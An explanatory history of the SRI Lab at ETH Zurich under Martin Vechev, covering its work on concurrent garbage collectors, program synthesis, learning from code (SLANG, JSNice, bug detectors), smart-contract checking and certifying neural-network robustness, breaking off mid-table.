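# The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich under Martin Vechev: founding, history and research phases

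## Martin Vechev's route to ETH Zurich and the first years of the lab

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab is part of the computer science department at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Martin Vechev has led the lab since its founding. Its research combines artificial intelligence with programming languages and security. Vechev also founded INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, and most of the 2026 papers listed on his INSAIT page are about how well language models (neural networks trained to predict text) handle mathematical proofs.

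The group began as the Software Reliability Lab and at first worked largely on concurrent programs, in which several activities run at once and can interfere with one another. Vechev had worked on such programs since his doctorate. The lab's early work had little to do with artificial intelligence.

Vechev comes from Sofia. By his own account, he took a bachelor's degree at Simon Fraser University in Canada (1996 to 2001) and a doctorate at Cambridge (2003 to 2008), and was a research staff member at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011. The President of Bulgaria's *Martin Vechev*, a short profile of him as a 2009 prizewinner, dates his doctoral defence to 2007. Both dates could be right if Cambridge conferred the degree a year after the defence. While at Cambridge, he was already writing papers on garbage collection with IBM researchers.

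### One algorithm behind many garbage collectors

A running program creates objects in an area of memory called the heap, and these objects hold pointers to one another. An object becomes garbage once the program can no longer reach it by following pointers from a fixed set of starting points, called the roots. A garbage collector finds such objects and frees their memory. A mark-and-sweep collector first marks every object it can reach from the roots, then frees the unmarked ones. The simplest approach is to halt the program during collection, but the pause is long on a heap of several gigabytes, and even a short pause may be too long for a real-time system.

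A concurrent collector therefore marks objects while the program runs, and can mistakenly free an object the program still needs. Suppose the collector has scanned object A but has not reached object B, which holds the only pointer to object C. The program then copies that pointer into A and erases it from B. The collector scans B, finds no pointer to C, and does not go back to A. C is left unmarked, so the sweep frees it, and A now points to memory that may soon hold something else. The error occurs only with this timing, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.

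Well-known computer scientists made mistakes in designing concurrent garbage collectors. Vechev, Yahav and Bacon describe several in their 2006 paper, *Correctness-Preserving Derivation of Concurrent Garbage Collection Algorithms*. Steele's pioneering algorithm contained an error, which he later corrected. Stenning and Woodger found another in Dijkstra's algorithm, and a later collector for the programming language ML also had one. Some algorithms were correct but had faulty proofs. Because each design was different, a proof for one was of no use for the next.

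Designers had two main remedies for the vanishing object. An incremental-update collector, in the style of Dijkstra and Steele, tracks pointers that the program stores in already scanned places and processes them later. A snapshot collector, in the style of Yuasa, keeps everything that was reachable when the collection began. An object that dies during the collection therefore stays in memory as "floating garbage" until the next one, but the collector has less to recheck and can finish sooner.

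In *Derivation and evaluation of concurrent collectors* (2005), Vechev, David Bacon, Perry Cheng and David Grove showed that both styles of concurrent collector follow from a single abstract algorithm. They started from an algorithm with very exact bookkeeping and derived the known collectors by making it less precise, so that it leaves more garbage behind. They also derived a new hybrid collector.

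They then built the algorithms into J9, IBM's virtual machine for Java, and compared them on five benchmarks. The incremental-update collectors needed less memory on three of the five but took longer on four, because they had to repeat work in the final phase. The hybrid used about as much memory as the incremental-update collectors and avoided the repeated work. Five benchmarks on one virtual machine are weak evidence for ranking the two styles in general, but the comparison is fairer than most because all the collectors shared one framework, so differences in unrelated engineering should matter less.

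The 2006 paper made the derivation formal. Its model keeps a log *P*, which gains an entry whenever the collector follows a pointer field or the program redirects a pointer or creates an object. Each entry records the object, the field, and the old and new values. The fields the collector has already followed form the "wavefront", *W*(*P*). A function named *expose* reads the log and returns extra objects to mark. The rest of the algorithm stays fixed, so choosing a different *expose* gives a different collector.

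For the most precise version, which Vechev and colleagues named Apex, the function is

*expose*(*P*) = { current content of field *f* of object *o* : some entry *i* in *P* changed (*o*, *f*), and (*o*, *f*) was in *W* before entry *i* }

The collector rechecks every field that the program changed after the collector had passed it. In the example above, A's field is one of these. It now contains C, so the collector marks C.

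Exact rescanning is expensive, and cheaper collectors settle for an approximation. One of these, which Vechev, Yahav and colleagues, in *CGCExplorer*, describe in a paper of 2007, counts pointers. For each object *o* it computes

*M*(*o*) = *M*⁺(*o*) − *M*⁻(*o*)

where *M*⁺ is the number of pointers to *o* that the program has stored behind the wavefront and *M*⁻ the number it has removed from there. Every object with *M* above zero gets a mark. To save memory, the count can have a ceiling at which it sticks. With a ceiling of one, a single bit per object is enough. If the program stores a pointer behind the wavefront and then deletes it, the bit stays set, and the object survives the collection even though it may be dead. That wastes some memory for a while, but no live object is lost.

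This trade-off appears throughout program analysis, which computes facts about how a program can behave, often without running it. An analysis is *sound* if it never declares something safe when it isn't. The fewer safe things it fails to confirm, the more *precise* it is. Similarly, a garbage collector must never free a live object while the program runs, and it should keep few dead ones. The collectors Vechev derived never free a live object, but they keep more dead ones in exchange for speed or simplicity.

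In 2006, Vechev and colleagues had proved that their transformations preserve correctness, but they had not yet proved Apex itself correct. The collectors derived from Apex were therefore guaranteed to be correct only if Apex was. This approach would still save work, because one proof about a simple algorithm would cover a large family of collectors.

### Searching for correct programs

The derived collectors were easy to reason about but too slow to use. Marking steps and pointer writes ran as large atomic blocks, which no other operation could interrupt, and the bookkeeping could take up more memory than the heap itself. CGCExplorer was an attempt to turn these collectors into practical algorithms, partly automatically. It is an early example in Vechev's work of program synthesis, which automatically generates a program, or a missing part of one, from a specification.

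Vechev and colleagues did some of the conversion by hand, replacing the log with a little data for each object: a bit that records whether the collector has marked it, a bit per field for the wavefront, and the pointer count. For the search that follows, a human designer supplies "building blocks", which are small steps for the collector and the program, along with constraints on how they may use the shared data. The system combines the blocks in different ways and checks each resulting algorithm. If there are too many combinations to cover, the designer starts with a few blocks and tight constraints, looks for a common pattern in the resulting algorithms, and runs a richer search restricted to that pattern.

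The check uses model checking, which explores every state a system can reach. A heap has no fixed size, so there are infinitely many states and no computer can visit them one by one. The model checker therefore groups many concrete states into one abstract state and explores the abstract states instead. Abstract interpretation, the general theory behind this step, analyses a program with sets of possible values, such as ranges, instead of single values. One pass then covers all runs, so if no abstract state contains an error, no real run does either.

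The search derived over 100 correct algorithms from more than 1,600,000 candidates, with different trade-offs between memory, synchronization and precision. These algorithms need only their individual building blocks to be atomic. Roughly one candidate in 16,000 passed, which helps explain why people found such algorithms hard to write by hand. The number of correct candidates is probably higher, because a sound check with limited precision can reject a correct one.

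Vechev and colleagues acknowledged that their setting was modest. They allowed one collector and one program thread, and synthesized only the marking phase, which is the hardest part to get right. The abstraction may also need to change if the building blocks change. They left turning the results into machine code for future work. Still, their search covered a much wider space than earlier searches for collectors, which had not varied how much the collector and the program could overlap.

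CGCExplorer keeps the abstraction fixed during the search and varies only the algorithm. Vechev, Eran Yahav and Greta Yorsh dropped that restriction in *Abstraction-Guided Synthesis of Synchronization* (2010), written while Vechev was at IBM. Their method starts with a concurrent program that may lack necessary synchronization, a property the program should satisfy, and an abstraction. The analysis looks for an interleaving, a possible ordering of the threads' steps, that could violate the property. When it finds one, the method either refines the abstraction, in case the alarm is false, or restricts the program so that this interleaving can no longer occur. It repeats this until no alarm remains.

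A small example shows why both moves make sense. A variable *x* starts at 0. One thread sets it to 1 or 3, depending on an input, and then to 5. A second thread may compute 10/(*x* − 2) at any moment. No run divides by zero, because *x* is never 2. But an analysis that works with ranges has to represent *x* between the first thread's two steps as the range from 1 to 3. That range includes 2, so the analysis raises a false alarm.

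Refinement would mean also tracking whether *x* is odd. It is always odd between the two steps, so it can't be 2, and the alarm disappears without any change to the program. Restriction would mean making the first thread's two steps atomic. The second thread could then read only 0 or 5, and plain ranges would be enough for the proof. The program would lose some concurrency, however, because it would forbid a harmless interleaving. If *x* really could be 2 between the steps, no sound refinement would remove the alarm, and only restriction would help.

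Here a programmer can accept a slightly slower program so that an analysis needing little computation can prove it correct, whereas conventional verification takes the program as given and works on the proof. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the forbidden interleaving would have occurred and how much computation a finer analysis would need.

### The Software Reliability Lab

Vechev's start at ETH Zurich is usually dated to 2012, but on 13 November 2011 he was already advertising places in the "newly formed Software Reliability Lab" in *PhD and Postdoc positions at ETH Zurich*, a message to an online discussion group (Vechev, 2011). He listed three areas: static and dynamic program analysis, synthesis and verification of concurrent programs, and programming languages. Static analysis examines a program without running it, while dynamic analysis examines it as it runs. Machine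 learning was not on the list, but it is now among the backgrounds that the SRI Lab asks for, along with program synthesis, security and programming languages.

Conference biographies roughly trace Vechev's rise at ETH. SPLASH 2015's *Martin Vechev* lists him as an assistant professor, as does his profile for the 2017 edition of PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages, whose programme he chaired that year. Both profiles use the lab's original name, which has since changed. By PLDI 2020 he was an associate professor, so that promotion probably fell between 2017 and 2020. The ETH Board's *23 new professors appointed at the two Federal Institutes of Technology* (2022) announced his promotion to full professor on 10 March 2022.

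The lab's first doctoral students, Andrei Dan and Veselin Raychev, appear to have arrived in 2012. The SRI Lab's news entries are undated, but they list the two between papers for PLDI 2012 and a summer school of the same year. Just before that, they list a three-year grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation on "Practical Synthesis", a title that fits the direction of the IBM work. Dimitar Dimitrov joined as a doctoral student around early 2013.

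Raychev's first large project at the lab was in dynamic analysis. With Vechev and Manu Sridharan, he built EventRacer, a tool that finds timing errors in web pages. *Effective Race Detection for Event-Driven Programs* (2013) describes the tool. A web page runs its scripts in short pieces, one after another, in response to events such as a click, a timer or the arrival of a file. Two pieces never run at the same time, but their order can depend on the network and on the user. Suppose a page displays a button while the script behind it is still loading. If the user clicks before the script arrives, as can happen on a slow connection, the click calls a function that does not exist yet.

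EventRacer records which parts of memory each event reads and writes during one visit to a web page. It also works out which events had to happen in a certain order. For example, a timer cannot fire before a script has set it. Two events *race* if they use the same piece of memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces one to happen before the other.

By itself, this test produces far too many reports, because programmers often build their own synchronization out of ordinary variables. For example, a script may set a "ready" flag when its data are complete, and the click handler may check the flag before it touches the data. The accesses to the flag race on purpose, but the test also reports a race for every data variable, even though the flag protects them all.

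Raychev, Vechev and Sridharan addressed this with what they called race coverage. The race on the flag *covers* the races on the data if the accesses to the data must happen in a fixed order whenever the two accesses to the flag happen in the order the tool observed. EventRacer leaves covered races out of its main report, so the developer has one race to examine and can decide whether the flag works as intended.

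Speed was a separate problem, because standard race detectors keep a table for each thread with an entry for every other thread, and these tables soon become enormous if each event counts as its own thread. EventRacer groups events into chains, in which each event has to follow the one before, and needs only one entry per chain. On a number of public web sites, it was faster and more precise than earlier detectors. It also found many harmful races, most of which those detectors could not find.

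A tool like EventRacer cannot prove that a page has no races, because it examines only the code that ran during the recorded visit. The collector work had required soundness, which made it less precise. With EventRacer, the lab accepted a weaker guarantee to get reports short enough for a developer to read. The paper won an Outstanding Artifact Award, a prize for the software behind a paper, at the OOPSLA programming conference in 2013, and the SRI Lab opened a web site for the tool. Raychev later worked on programming tools that learn from large collections of other people's code.

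## Learning from large collections of code, from 2014

The collector proofs and EventRacer relied only on the program being analyzed. From 2014, the lab also used code written by other programmers. People repeatedly solve the same small problems, and public sites such as GitHub hold millions of their solutions. A tool can learn from this "big code" what programs usually look like, then guess what is missing from a new one. The guess may be wrong, but this approach can address questions that logic can't settle, such as what would be a good name for a variable.

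### Filling gaps in Android programs

*Code Completion with Statistical Language Models* (2014), by Raychev, Vechev and Yahav, addressed a common annoyance for programmers, that a software library's methods (the operations a program calls on an object) often have to be called in a particular order. Android's video recorder, for example, has seven internal states. With the paper's tool, SLANG, a programmer types a question mark where a call is missing and gets a ranked list of suggestions.

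SLANG treats each call as a word and the series of calls involving one object as a sentence. Static analysis extracts these sentences from existing code. A program may refer to one object through several variables, so the analysis first works out which variables may point to the same object (alias analysis). The extraction follows each loop at most twice and ignores sequences of more than 16 calls. These shortcuts do little harm to training data, though they would invalidate a proof of correctness.

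A language model then assigns each sentence a probability. The simpler of the two models in SLANG, a trigram model, predicts each word from the two before it:

*P*(*w*₁ … *w*ₘ) = ∏ *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*ᵢ₋₂, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

One of SLANG's two models estimates the probabilities of calls mainly by counting. The other, a recurrent neural network, keeps a running summary of the sequence of calls, so it can pick up links between distant ones. The best version of SLANG averaged the two models.

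Several sentences can share a gap. In one of the paper's examples, a program checks the length of a text message and splits the message if it is too long. The branches for long and short messages each contain a gap. In the short branch, the most likely next call for the message object is a second *length*, which gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.0132, against 0.0017 with *sendTextMessage*. But the same gap also belongs to the sentence of the object that manages messages, where *sendTextMessage* is the most likely call, at 0.0073. SLANG picks the combination with the highest average probability among those that fill each gap with the same call in every sentence. It correctly suggests *sendTextMessage* for short messages and *sendMultipartTextMessage* for long ones.

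Raychev and colleagues trained SLANG on 3,090,194 Android methods and tested it on 84 programs with gaps. The desired call was among the top three suggestions for 76 programs (90%) and came first for 58. They had picked 34 of the programs themselves, so the other 50, which had randomly placed gaps, are the fairer test. The desired call was among the top three suggestions for 45 of those 50 and came first for 31.

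Without alias analysis, the trigram model trained on all the data ranked the right call first in 42 cases. With alias analysis, it did so in 41 cases when trained on a tenth of the data and in 57 when trained on all of it. Adding the neural network raised the total only to 58, though the network took over nine hours to train, compared with 14 seconds for the trigram model. Most of the gain in 2014 therefore came from program analysis, which the lab already knew well.

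### JSNice: names and types together

Websites often minify their JavaScript before sending it to a browser, shortening it by replacing the names of local variables with single letters. The program behaves as before, but people can hardly read it. In *Predicting Program Properties from “Big Code”* (2015), Raychev, Vechev and Krause presented JSNice, which guesses the lost names. It also guesses types, such as whether a value is a number or text.

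JSNice turns the program into a graph of its elements. When it predicts names, the unknown elements are the local variables. The known elements include constants, global variables and the names of properties and methods, which minification does not change. An edge joins two elements that are related in the code and records their relation, for example that one is to the left of a "less than" sign and the other to the right.

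A conditional random field, a statistical model for predicting many related things at once, then scores complete sets of names:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*w* · *f*(*y*, *x*)) / *Z*(*x*)

*x* is the program and *y* assigns a name to every unknown element. Most features in *f* are triples, such as *i* < *len*, made up of two names and a relation that occurred together in the training data. The vector *f*(*y*, *x*) counts how often each triple occurs under the assignment *y*, and *w* holds a learned weight for each. *Z*(*x*) adds up the numerator over all possible assignments so that the probabilities sum to 1. Because *Z*(*x*) is the same for every *y*, the most likely assignment is the one with the highest score *w* · *f*(*y*, *x*).

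Take this shortened function:

`function a() { var t = screen.width; var n = screen.height; return t * n; }`

Suppose the graph has three edges. One connects *t* to the known name *width*, one connects *n* to *height*, and one connects *t* to *n* because the code multiplies them. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Names for *t* and *n* | Edge *t*–*width* | Edge *n*–*height* | Edge *t*–*n* | Score |
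|---|---|---|---|---|
| width, height | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| w, h | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| w, height | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| width, h | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

If JSNice chose each name separately, it would name *t* "w" and *n* "height", a combination programmers rarely write. Scoring the names together favours "width" and "height". If these four assignments were the only ones possible, the formula would give that pair a probability of 31% and the next most likely pair 28%.

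To learn the weights, one could try to make the true names in the training programs as probable as possible. That would require *Z*(*x*), a sum over an astronomical number of assignments. Raychev and colleagues used max-margin training instead, which asks the true names *y*\* to beat every alternative *y*′ by a margin:

*w* · *f*(*y*\*, *x*) ≥ *w* · *f*(*y*′, *x*) + Δ(*y*\*, *y*′)

Δ is the number of names that differ, so a worse answer has to lose by more. Usually no weights satisfy all these conditions, and training reduces the total shortfall. At each step, it takes a random program and searches for the alternative with the largest score plus Δ. It then updates the weights:

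*w* ← *w* + *α* (*f*(*y*\*, *x*) − *f*(*y*′, *x*))

where *α* is a small step size. Suppose the programmer really wrote "width" and "height". They already win in the example, but only by 0.1, and the required margin over "w" and "h" is 2. With *α* = 0.1, one step adds 0.1 to each of the three weights behind the true names and subtracts 0.1 from each of the three behind the rival. The scores become 1.3 and 0.6.

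After each step, training also limits every weight to between zero and a fixed maximum, so that no single quirk of the training data can dominate. Bielik, Raychev and Vechev later described choosing a good limit of this kind, known as regularization, as a key step in making JSNice accurate.

Finding the best assignment is also hard because a variable may have thousands of possible names. JSNice starts from some initial assignment and goes through the variables one by one, keeping a new name only if the score rises. For each edge, it tries only names from the 64 highest-weighted matching triples. This search can get stuck, as in the table, where changing either "w" or "h" alone lowers the score even though changing both would raise it. JSNice also tries changing both ends of an edge at once to avoid this. It may still miss the best assignment, but it takes about 0.11 seconds per program on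 average, compared with 115 seconds for a simple search that tries every name.

Raychev and colleagues trained JSNice on 324,501 files from 10,517 GitHub projects. To test it, they minified 2,710 files from 50 BitBucket projects. JSNice restored 63.4% of the names exactly, and sensible synonyms counted as errors. Leaving the minified files as they were would have scored 25.3%, since minification leaves some names unchanged. Predicting each name separately lowered the result to 54.1%, about the same drop as from discarding 90% of the training data.

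JSNice predicted types for 66.9% of function parameters, and 81.6% of those predictions matched the programmer's own annotation, so it matched the annotations for about 55% of all the parameters. Some of the programmers' annotations were wrong. Of 396 annotated programs, only 107 passed an automatic type checker as written, while 227 passed with JSNice's types. That total includes 141 programs that had failed with the original annotations, but 21 programs that had passed now failed.

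More than 30,000 developers used JSNice in the week after its release. According to the SRI Lab, Slashdot, Hacker News and Reddit all featured it. In 2019, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave Vechev its Robin Milner Young Researcher Award, with a citation that listed JSNice as an example of his pioneering work. Raychev's dissertation received an honourable mention in ACM's doctoral award.

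The main weakness of these methods is that a likely answer is not guaranteed to be correct. JSNice avoids breaking the program when it renames variables by forbidding reserved words and never giving two variables in the same scope the same name. But a plausible wrong name can still mislead a reader. For types, Raychev and colleagues suggested alternating between predicting types and testing them with a type checker. Tools that learn to spot bugs usually have no such checker, so a developer has to inspect every warning.

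### Learned bug detectors on real bugs

Seven years after JSNice, *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) examined how badly learned bug detectors can perform when the code they check differs from the code they were trained on. It covered three kinds of mistake in Python programs: using the wrong variable, using the wrong operator, and swapping two arguments of a function. For example, a condition in one image-processing library tested the horizontal shift twice when the second test should have checked the vertical shift.

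Real bugs are hard to collect, so most researchers had made their own by altering correct code. Detectors trained on these artificial bugs often scored above 90% on tests made the same way, but fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software were right.

He and colleagues reproduced the failure with a detector for wrong variables, built on CuBERT, a neural network pretrained on source code. The detector was nearly perfect on artificial bugs. When they replaced these with real bugs, the share it found fell by 56 percentage points. When they also added a realistic amount of correct code, only 3% of its warnings were right.

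Much of the second drop is due to the rarity of bugs in the final test set, which had 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. Even a detector that caught every bug and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct functions would produce about 3,100 false alarms, so only one warning in ten would be right. Bugs are probably even rarer in real code. He and colleagues cited an estimate of one buggy program to 2,000 correct ones.

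Their remedy was to train in two phases. The first used about 150,000 artificial bugs for each kind of mistake and as many correct functions, which taught the network what to look for. The second used a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions or more. In both phases, the training gave less weight to examples the network already classified with confidence, so the mass of easy, correct functions did not drown out the rest. Results on real bugs changed as follows:

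| Kind of bug | Warnings that were right, artificial bugs only | Warnings that were right, two phases | Bugs found, artificial bugs only | Bugs found, two phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 3% | 65% | 35% | 14% |
| Wrong operator | 10% | 52% | 49% | 44% |
| Swapped arguments | 1% | 74% | 40% | 6% |

The new detectors raise far fewer false alarms but miss more bugs. The increase in missed bugs is small for wrong operators, but the detector for swapped arguments gave only 19 warnings, of which 14 were right, and missed 232 of the 246 bugs. Any detector can be made more reliable by raising the confidence required for a warning, so He and colleagues also compared performance across all confidence thresholds. By that measure, two-phase training was three to four times better for wrong variables and wrong operators. It had no clear advantage for swapped arguments, where the gain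 in reliability probably came mostly from giving fewer warnings.

They also ran the detectors on the latest versions of more than a thousand open-source projects and inspected 100 warnings of each kind. For wrong variables, 50 were bugs and 10 were less serious code quality problems, a rate developers might well accept. For wrong operators, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality problems, mostly breaches of Python conventions. For swapped arguments, 80 were false alarms, far more than the test set had suggested, so developers would still waste most of their time checking these warnings.

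### BIGCODE and DeepCode

After SLANG and JSNice, Vechev received a Starting Grant from the European Research Council for the BIGCODE project. The grant was worth 1.5 million euros and ran from April 2016 to March 2021, according to grant data on the site Opendata, web and dolomites. The project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists its aims as generating programs, predicting their properties, and translating them into another programming language or a human language.

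The second aim led to direct successors of JSNice. DeGuard recovers readable names in Android apps, and DEBIN predicts the information that compilers strip from finished programs. The project's last progress report, CORDIS's *Learning from Big Code*, lists both, along with models of code that people can interpret and a method for generating an app's screen layout from a picture. It also describes work on the robustness of neural networks in general, which extends well beyond code.

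Vechev looked back on the grant in *Building the next generation AI systems* (2021), an interview the European Research Council published in the grant's final month. By then JSNice had hundreds of thousands of users. Asked whether his approach could still compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Vechev said it was "significantly superior" to anything GPT-3 could do or would be able to do with its current approach, because such models could not reason. He favoured combining learning with symbolic search. His forecast was poor, since GPT-3's successors now write and repair whole programs.

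DeepCode, which Vechev co-founded in 2016, was the commercial branch of this research. It learned from billions of lines of open-source code how to find defects in new code and suggest repairs. Vechev compared the product to Grammarly, which suggests corrections to English sentences. Global University Venturing's *Snyk executes purchase of DeepCode* traces DeepCode to a 2013 prototype and puts its funding at $5.2 million or more.

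Snyk, a security company that investors had just valued at $2.6 billion, announced its purchase of DeepCode on 23 September 2020 in *Accelerating our developer-first vision with DeepCode* (2020). The deal closed on 5 November, according to *Snyk acquires DeepCode* (2021), a notice from VISCHER, the law firm that advised Snyk in Switzerland. The companies did not disclose the price.

### Proofs for blockchain contracts

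A parallel line of work kept formal guarantees. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and many of them control money. Tsankov, Gervais and colleagues (2018) presented *Securify*, a checker for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. It extracts facts about how parts of a contract depend on one another, then compares them with two sets of patterns. A match with a compliance pattern proves that the contract has a given security property, and a match with a violation pattern proves that it does not. One such property, listed in *Security Analysis Methods on Ethereum Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2019), is that a contract never updates its stored data after calling another contract, which might call back while the records are out of date. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) notes that contracts can be analyzed more deeply than most software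 because they are short and run on a well-defined machine. It rates Securify as "sound (or approximately sound)" for particular classes of flaw. By the time the Securify paper appeared, users had submitted more than 18,000 contracts to the tool. In October 2017, Vechev co-founded ChainSecurity, a spin-off that audited contracts and found a flaw that delayed a planned Ethereum upgrade. In January 2020, PwC Switzerland (2020) announced that the ChainSecurity team was joining it. CoinDesk's *PwC Switzerland incorporates ChainSecurity team to expand blockchain audit tools* counted seven engineers and described the move as an acquisition in all but name, while Vechev calls it an acquisition.

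## Proving properties of neural networks, from 2018

A neural network is also a program, but it consists of thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell how it will behave by reading them. It may label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a slightly altered copy that looks the same to a human viewer. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. A network is robust around an image if no change up to a chosen size alters its answer.

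Testing can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels are almost white. Brightening each of these pixels independently can produce more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ different images. Their tool, AI2, proved in a single pass that a network labels all of them as an 8.

### AI2: abstract interpretation for networks

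AI2 applies abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. Networks suit this method because they have no loops and consist mostly of simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up with a constant, and usually applies the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. AI2 starts with a geometric shape that contains every permitted version of the image. For each layer, it computes a new shape that contains every possible output. If all points in the last shape lead to the right label, the network is robust around that image.

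The simplest shape is a box, which gives each value its own range and ignores any connection between values. A zonotope can record that two values rise and fall together. Suppose the possible inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) are (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a neuron computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂. The smallest box has *x*₁ between 0 and 2 and *x*₂ between 1 and 3, so the result could be anything from −3 to 3. A zonotope can describe the inputs as

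*x*₁ = 1 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, *x*₂ = 2 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*c*

with *a*, *b* and *c* between −1 and 1. The result is then 0.5*a* + *b* − 0.5*c*, which lies between −2 and 2. The shared term *a* partly cancels, so the zonotope proves that the result is never below −2, which the box can't.

At a ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape where the neuron's input is zero. It leaves the positive part unchanged, flattens the negative part to zero, and encloses both in a new shape, which may include points that the network can never produce. To lose less precision, AI2 can keep several separate zonotopes, up to a fixed number, instead of enclosing everything in one.

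Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They took ten images from each set and six strengths of brightening, giving 60 properties to prove per network. The largest networks had 53,000 neurons. On the convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, AI2 finished within 1.5 minutes for digits and within an hour for photographs. On the convolutional digit network, AI2 proved no properties with boxes at the four largest strengths, but with zonotopes it proved 80% of the properties at two of those strengths.

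The leading earlier tool, Reluplex, was exact but slow. On a digit network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 45 of the 60 properties, while Reluplex proved none within the hour allowed for each. Reluplex did find real adversarial examples for some of the remaining 15. When AI2 fails to prove a property, the result doesn't show whether the network violates it or the shapes are too coarse. The experiment used only ten images, too few to measure a network's general robustness, so it mainly shows what size of network AI2 can handle.

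### DeepPoly: two linear bounds per neuron

AI2 used general-purpose shapes. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) adapted zonotopes to neural networks in a faster and more precise tool called DeepZ. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented its successor, DeepPoly, which instead gives each neuron a numerical range and one lower and one upper bound, both linear formulas in the values of earlier neurons.

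For a weighted sum, both bounds are simply the sum itself, so nothing is lost. A ReLU *h* = max(0, *x*) is also exact if its input *x* is never negative or never positive. The difficult case is an input range from *l* to *u* that includes zero on the way. DeepPoly then takes as its upper bound the straight line through the two ends of the curve:

*h* ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

Both *h* ≥ 0 and *h* ≥ *x* are valid lower bounds. DeepPoly keeps the one that leaves the smaller area between it and the upper line, which is *h* ≥ *x* if *u* is greater than −*l* and *h* ≥ 0 otherwise. Keeping both would be more precise, but the number of combinations could double with every neuron in a sum.

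A network might have an input *x* between −1 and 2, a neuron *h* = max(0, *x*) and an output *o* = *h* − *x*. Calculating with ranges alone puts *h* between 0 and 2 and −*x* between −2 and 1, so *o* lies between −2 and 3. This calculation treats *h* and *x* as unrelated, as if *h* could be 0 while *x* is 2.

DeepPoly has *l* = −1 and *u* = 2, so its bounds are

*x* ≤ *h* ≤ 2(*x* + 1)/3

Substituting them into *o* = *h* − *x* gives

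0 ≤ *o* ≤ 2/3 − *x*/3

The right-hand side is largest at *x* = −1, where it equals 1. So *o* lies between 0 and 1, which is exactly the range the network can produce. Using *h* ≥ 0 as the lower bound would only have given *o* ≥ −2.

In a deeper network, DeepPoly repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain, then inserts their ranges. To find a lower bound, it replaces each neuron with its lower bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper bound if it is negative. To prove that the network always chooses a given label, it bounds the difference between two output scores instead of each score separately. In the paper's main example, one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, but the difference is always between 1 and 4, so the first label has the higher score for every input in the range.

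Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of each data set, leaving out those the network misclassified. Every pixel could change independently by up to a fixed amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. On an ordinary digit network with 1,810 hidden neurons and changes of up to 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the images robust, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times faster on that network. The results for large convolutional networks, which had been through the special training described below, were closer:

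| Data and hidden neurons | Largest change | Proved, DeepZ | Proved, DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

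On these networks, DeepPoly took three to ten times as long and had a clear advantage only for the larger changes.

DeepPoly also certified robustness to rotation, which no earlier work had done in this form. For one image of the digit 3, it proved that a small network gives the right answer at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees, even if every pixel first changes by up to 0.001. A single shape containing all the rotated images was far too coarse, so Singh and colleagues divided the range into 220 slices of half a degree and proved each one separately, which took about eight minutes in total.

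The lab released ERAN, a public verifier that eventually included both DeepZ and DeepPoly, around the end of 2018. The lab's undated news list puts the release after the acceptance of its NIPS 2018 papers.

### Training networks that are easier to certify

A network can resist every known attack and still be almost impossible to certify. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produces many such networks. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained one on CIFAR-10 that withstood strong attacks on 72% of test images. Their verifier could not certify it on any of the first ten, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

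Mirman, Gehr and Vechev therefore made abstract interpretation part of training in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Their system, DiffAI, computes ranges for the output scores over all permitted changes to a training image. It assumes the worst case, with the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest for every wrong one. Training adjusts the weights so that the right label still scores highest in that case. This approach is called certified training.

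Its most common form uses boxes and goes by the name interval bound propagation. If a layer has weights *W* and constants *b*, and its inputs have midpoints *μ* and lie within *r* of them, the outputs have

*μ*′ = *Wμ* + *b*, *r*′ = |*W*| *r*

where |*W*| contains the weights without their signs. This costs little more than running the network twice. The formula also shows how each weight affects the final ranges, which is what training needs.

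Training with DeepPoly's bounds produced less robust networks than training with boxes, although Singh and colleagues had expected the opposite because DeepPoly's bounds are tighter. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit network with different bounds, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Tightness in this table measures how well each method certifies an ordinary network.

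| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% |
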